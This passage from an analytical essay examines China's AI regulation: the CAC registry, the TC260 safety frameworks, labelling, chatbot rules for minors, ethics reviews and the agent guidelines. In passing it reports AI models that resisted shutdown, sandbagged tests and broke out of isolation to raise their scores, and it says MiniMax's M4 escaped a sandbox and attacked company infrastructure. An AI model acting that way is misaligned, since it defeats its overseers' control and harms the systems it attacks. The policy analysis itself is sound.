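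The protections for delivery riders fit the case for putting documented harms first quite well. Journalists recorded injuries to identifiable people, and officials responded. The Party's loss of control over news feeds was not an injury to identifiable people. The CAC also published its draft chatbot rule months before Baidu, the search company, opened its chatbot to the general public, so most of the harms the rule covered could not yet have happened in China. If "premature" means acting before anyone has been hurt, that rule was premature too.

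Sheehan argues that other countries can learn from the structure of these rules even if they reject the content. A democracy could copy the off switch or the duty to get consent before faking someone's voice. The registry would need more changes because it covers services based on their political influence. A registry meant to find documented harms would have to cover hiring, lending and housing software, which has a negligible effect on public opinion.

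### Catastrophic risk enters as guidance

In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. It was the first to include an explicit scenario of future loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The committee could not rule out that AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle.

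The third version came out on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for work on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks. TC260 also urges vigilance about self-improving AI, in case it advances faster than people can predict and control. One passage describes models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of isolation to raise their scores and intruded on real outside systems. The committee names no company, but the last example closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. Algorithmic bias appears a few paragraphs later in the same list of risks.

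In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes the framework, which is not law, as guidance that regulators can still use as a ruler to measure companies. It may therefore carry more weight than a voluntary standard would in the United States, where regulators have less discretion. But developers can't tell from the framework which risks would require them to stop a release.

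The title is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to the state's idea of AI safety, and that parts of this idea are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Chinese officials and Western researchers can agree about the risk of losing control of AI and still mean different things by a "safe" chatbot.

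Most of the binding rules that China issued over the same period concern other subjects:

| Document | Issued | Binding on companies? | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, three versions | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes |
| Labelling rules | March 2025 | Yes | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, AI article | October 2025 | No specific duty | Only risk monitoring in general |
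| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Yes | Possibly, through project reviews |
| Rules on human-like chatbots | April 2026 | Yes | No |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidance | Partly: "operational loss of control" |

The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, extend the deepfake rule. Companies must add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data, and platforms must check for the hidden one. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening its monitoring of AI risks, but it doesn't specify what developers must do.

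The rules on human-like chatbots address a documented harm. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, compares the final text with the December 2025 draft in its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Officials narrowed the rules to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, which excludes tutoring bots and office assistants. They also dropped a requirement that a person take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal. Instead, the company must provide help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The protections for children became stricter. Children under 14 need a parent's consent, and companies may not offer any minor a virtual partner or family member. Since 15 July 2026, Chinese law has prohibited the kind of relationship that Megan Garcia's son formed with a Character.AI chatbot.

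The ethics review measures come closest to a binding duty on frontier developers because they apply to research as well as finished products. Universities and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. A company can use its own committee for the first review, so the measures rely on self-assessment, as SB 53 does. Concordia AI expects the measures' effect to depend on standards that officials have not yet written.

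The May guidelines on AI agents are more specific about the danger. Under them, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's misbehaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. But China has nothing comparable to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk.

### Why hasn't a binding rule followed?

Some influential Chinese experts didn't think catastrophic risk was urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Many Western sceptics reason the same way.

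Official concern has grown since then. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In September, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a warning from the country's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks. The Hugging Face attack probably contributed to this concern, though Chinese experts had written about these dangers before the attack.

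The government has also not decided whether it wants a general AI law. It announced preparations for one in 2023. By April 2026 three groups of legal scholars had published drafts, while two articles in state media argued that the time was not right or that such a law would be too rigid. The most recent draft, from Nanjing University, would prohibit large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside terrorism and harm to national security. In November officials described plans for new legislation and for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, found no timetable.

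Companies are also setting some limits themselves. Ma (2026) reports in the state-run Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that DeepSeek published a systemic risk policy in early December with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Another developer, MiniMax, withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public version. In testing, M4 had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked the company's own infrastructure. These precautions are sensible but voluntary, and MiniMax's test results suggest that Chinese developers now face the same hazard as American ones.

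Other legal measures apply to advanced models but do not fill the gap. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability in the autumn of 2026. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that someone harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault, and that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. These liability rules help only after someone has been harmed. Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, described in EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), would cover transfers abroad, but not how safely a company trains or tests a model in China.

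### Have the rules worked?

By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a press report, explains that an applicant must show how its product avoids 31 kinds of risk, from age and gender discrimination to "violating core socialist values". The local CAC office then sends the application to the central office for final approval.

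Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Angela Zhang, who writes that many companies now merely register their assessments with a local office, with Sheehan, who thinks regulators began treating registration more like licensing. Both may be right about different companies. An app built on a model that the CAC has already registered goes through a simpler local procedure, while the developer of a new model needs approval from Beijing before launch, which makes registration effectively a licence for that developer.

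Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that regulators have also sanctioned apps over labelling, including ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image generator Jimeng AI. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) finds that enforcement intensified that year, largely because of the labelling rules.

Filings and sanctions show that the CAC is active, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents. In November 2024, almost three years after the recommendation rule took effect, the four agencies that had issued it launched a campaign against algorithms that overcharged loyal customers or neglected delivery workers' rights. If platforms had been following the rule, the agencies would have had little reason to launch the campaign. A better test would use the platforms' own data to compare delivery workers' accidents and customers' prices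 before and after 2022. Without such a study, the benefit of China's worker protections is as uncertain as the benefit of New York's hiring audits.

Labels are somewhat easier to assess. They should reduce accidental deception by ordinary users of mainstream apps, but a criminal can still avoid them by using a foreign or open-weight model.

### Do narrow rules build capacity for later ones?

Sheehan argues that narrow rules taught Chinese regulators how to write broader ones. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, the officials reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies had to explain the algorithms with metaphors. Officials learned from such meetings what they didn't know and whom to ask or hire. The registry also gave them a standard form they could reuse in later rules, which Sheehan calls "regulatory scaffolding".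 The CAC listed better regulatory capacity among the aims of its deepfake rule, according to the Global Times.

The texts support the claim about reuse, since both later rules refer companies to the registry. The CAC also moved quickly, publishing its chatbot draft less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, while the EU needed more than three years to turn its first proposal into law. But practice with narrow rules doesn't fully explain the CAC's speed. The chatbot draft took its security assessment from an older rule on internet services that influence public opinion, and the agency had years of experience controlling online content. It also doesn't need to persuade an elected parliament.

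A narrow rule doesn't automatically build a regulator's capacity. Under New York's hiring law, city staff mostly waited for complaints, so they had little occasion to learn how the software works. In China, companies submit filings to the regulator, which questions them about what they submit. This takes companies time, and some had to make more than five filings for a single app because each covered a different algorithm.

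Such experience may not help much with catastrophic risk. An official who has read hundreds of filings knows where companies get their data and how they filter answers, but hasn't learned to test whether an agent can take over a network. Britain's AI Security Institute acquired that skill by hiring specialists and running experiments, with no registry or earlier AI law to build on. China's own testing programme still concentrates on more familiar problems. The state-led benchmark begun in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

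The CAC can already keep a chatbot off the market until it passes an assessment. If officials added tests for hacking or help with biological weapons, China could have a binding check on many frontier models without a new law. The check would still come too late to prevent an accident during testing, and it would miss a model that a company used only internally.
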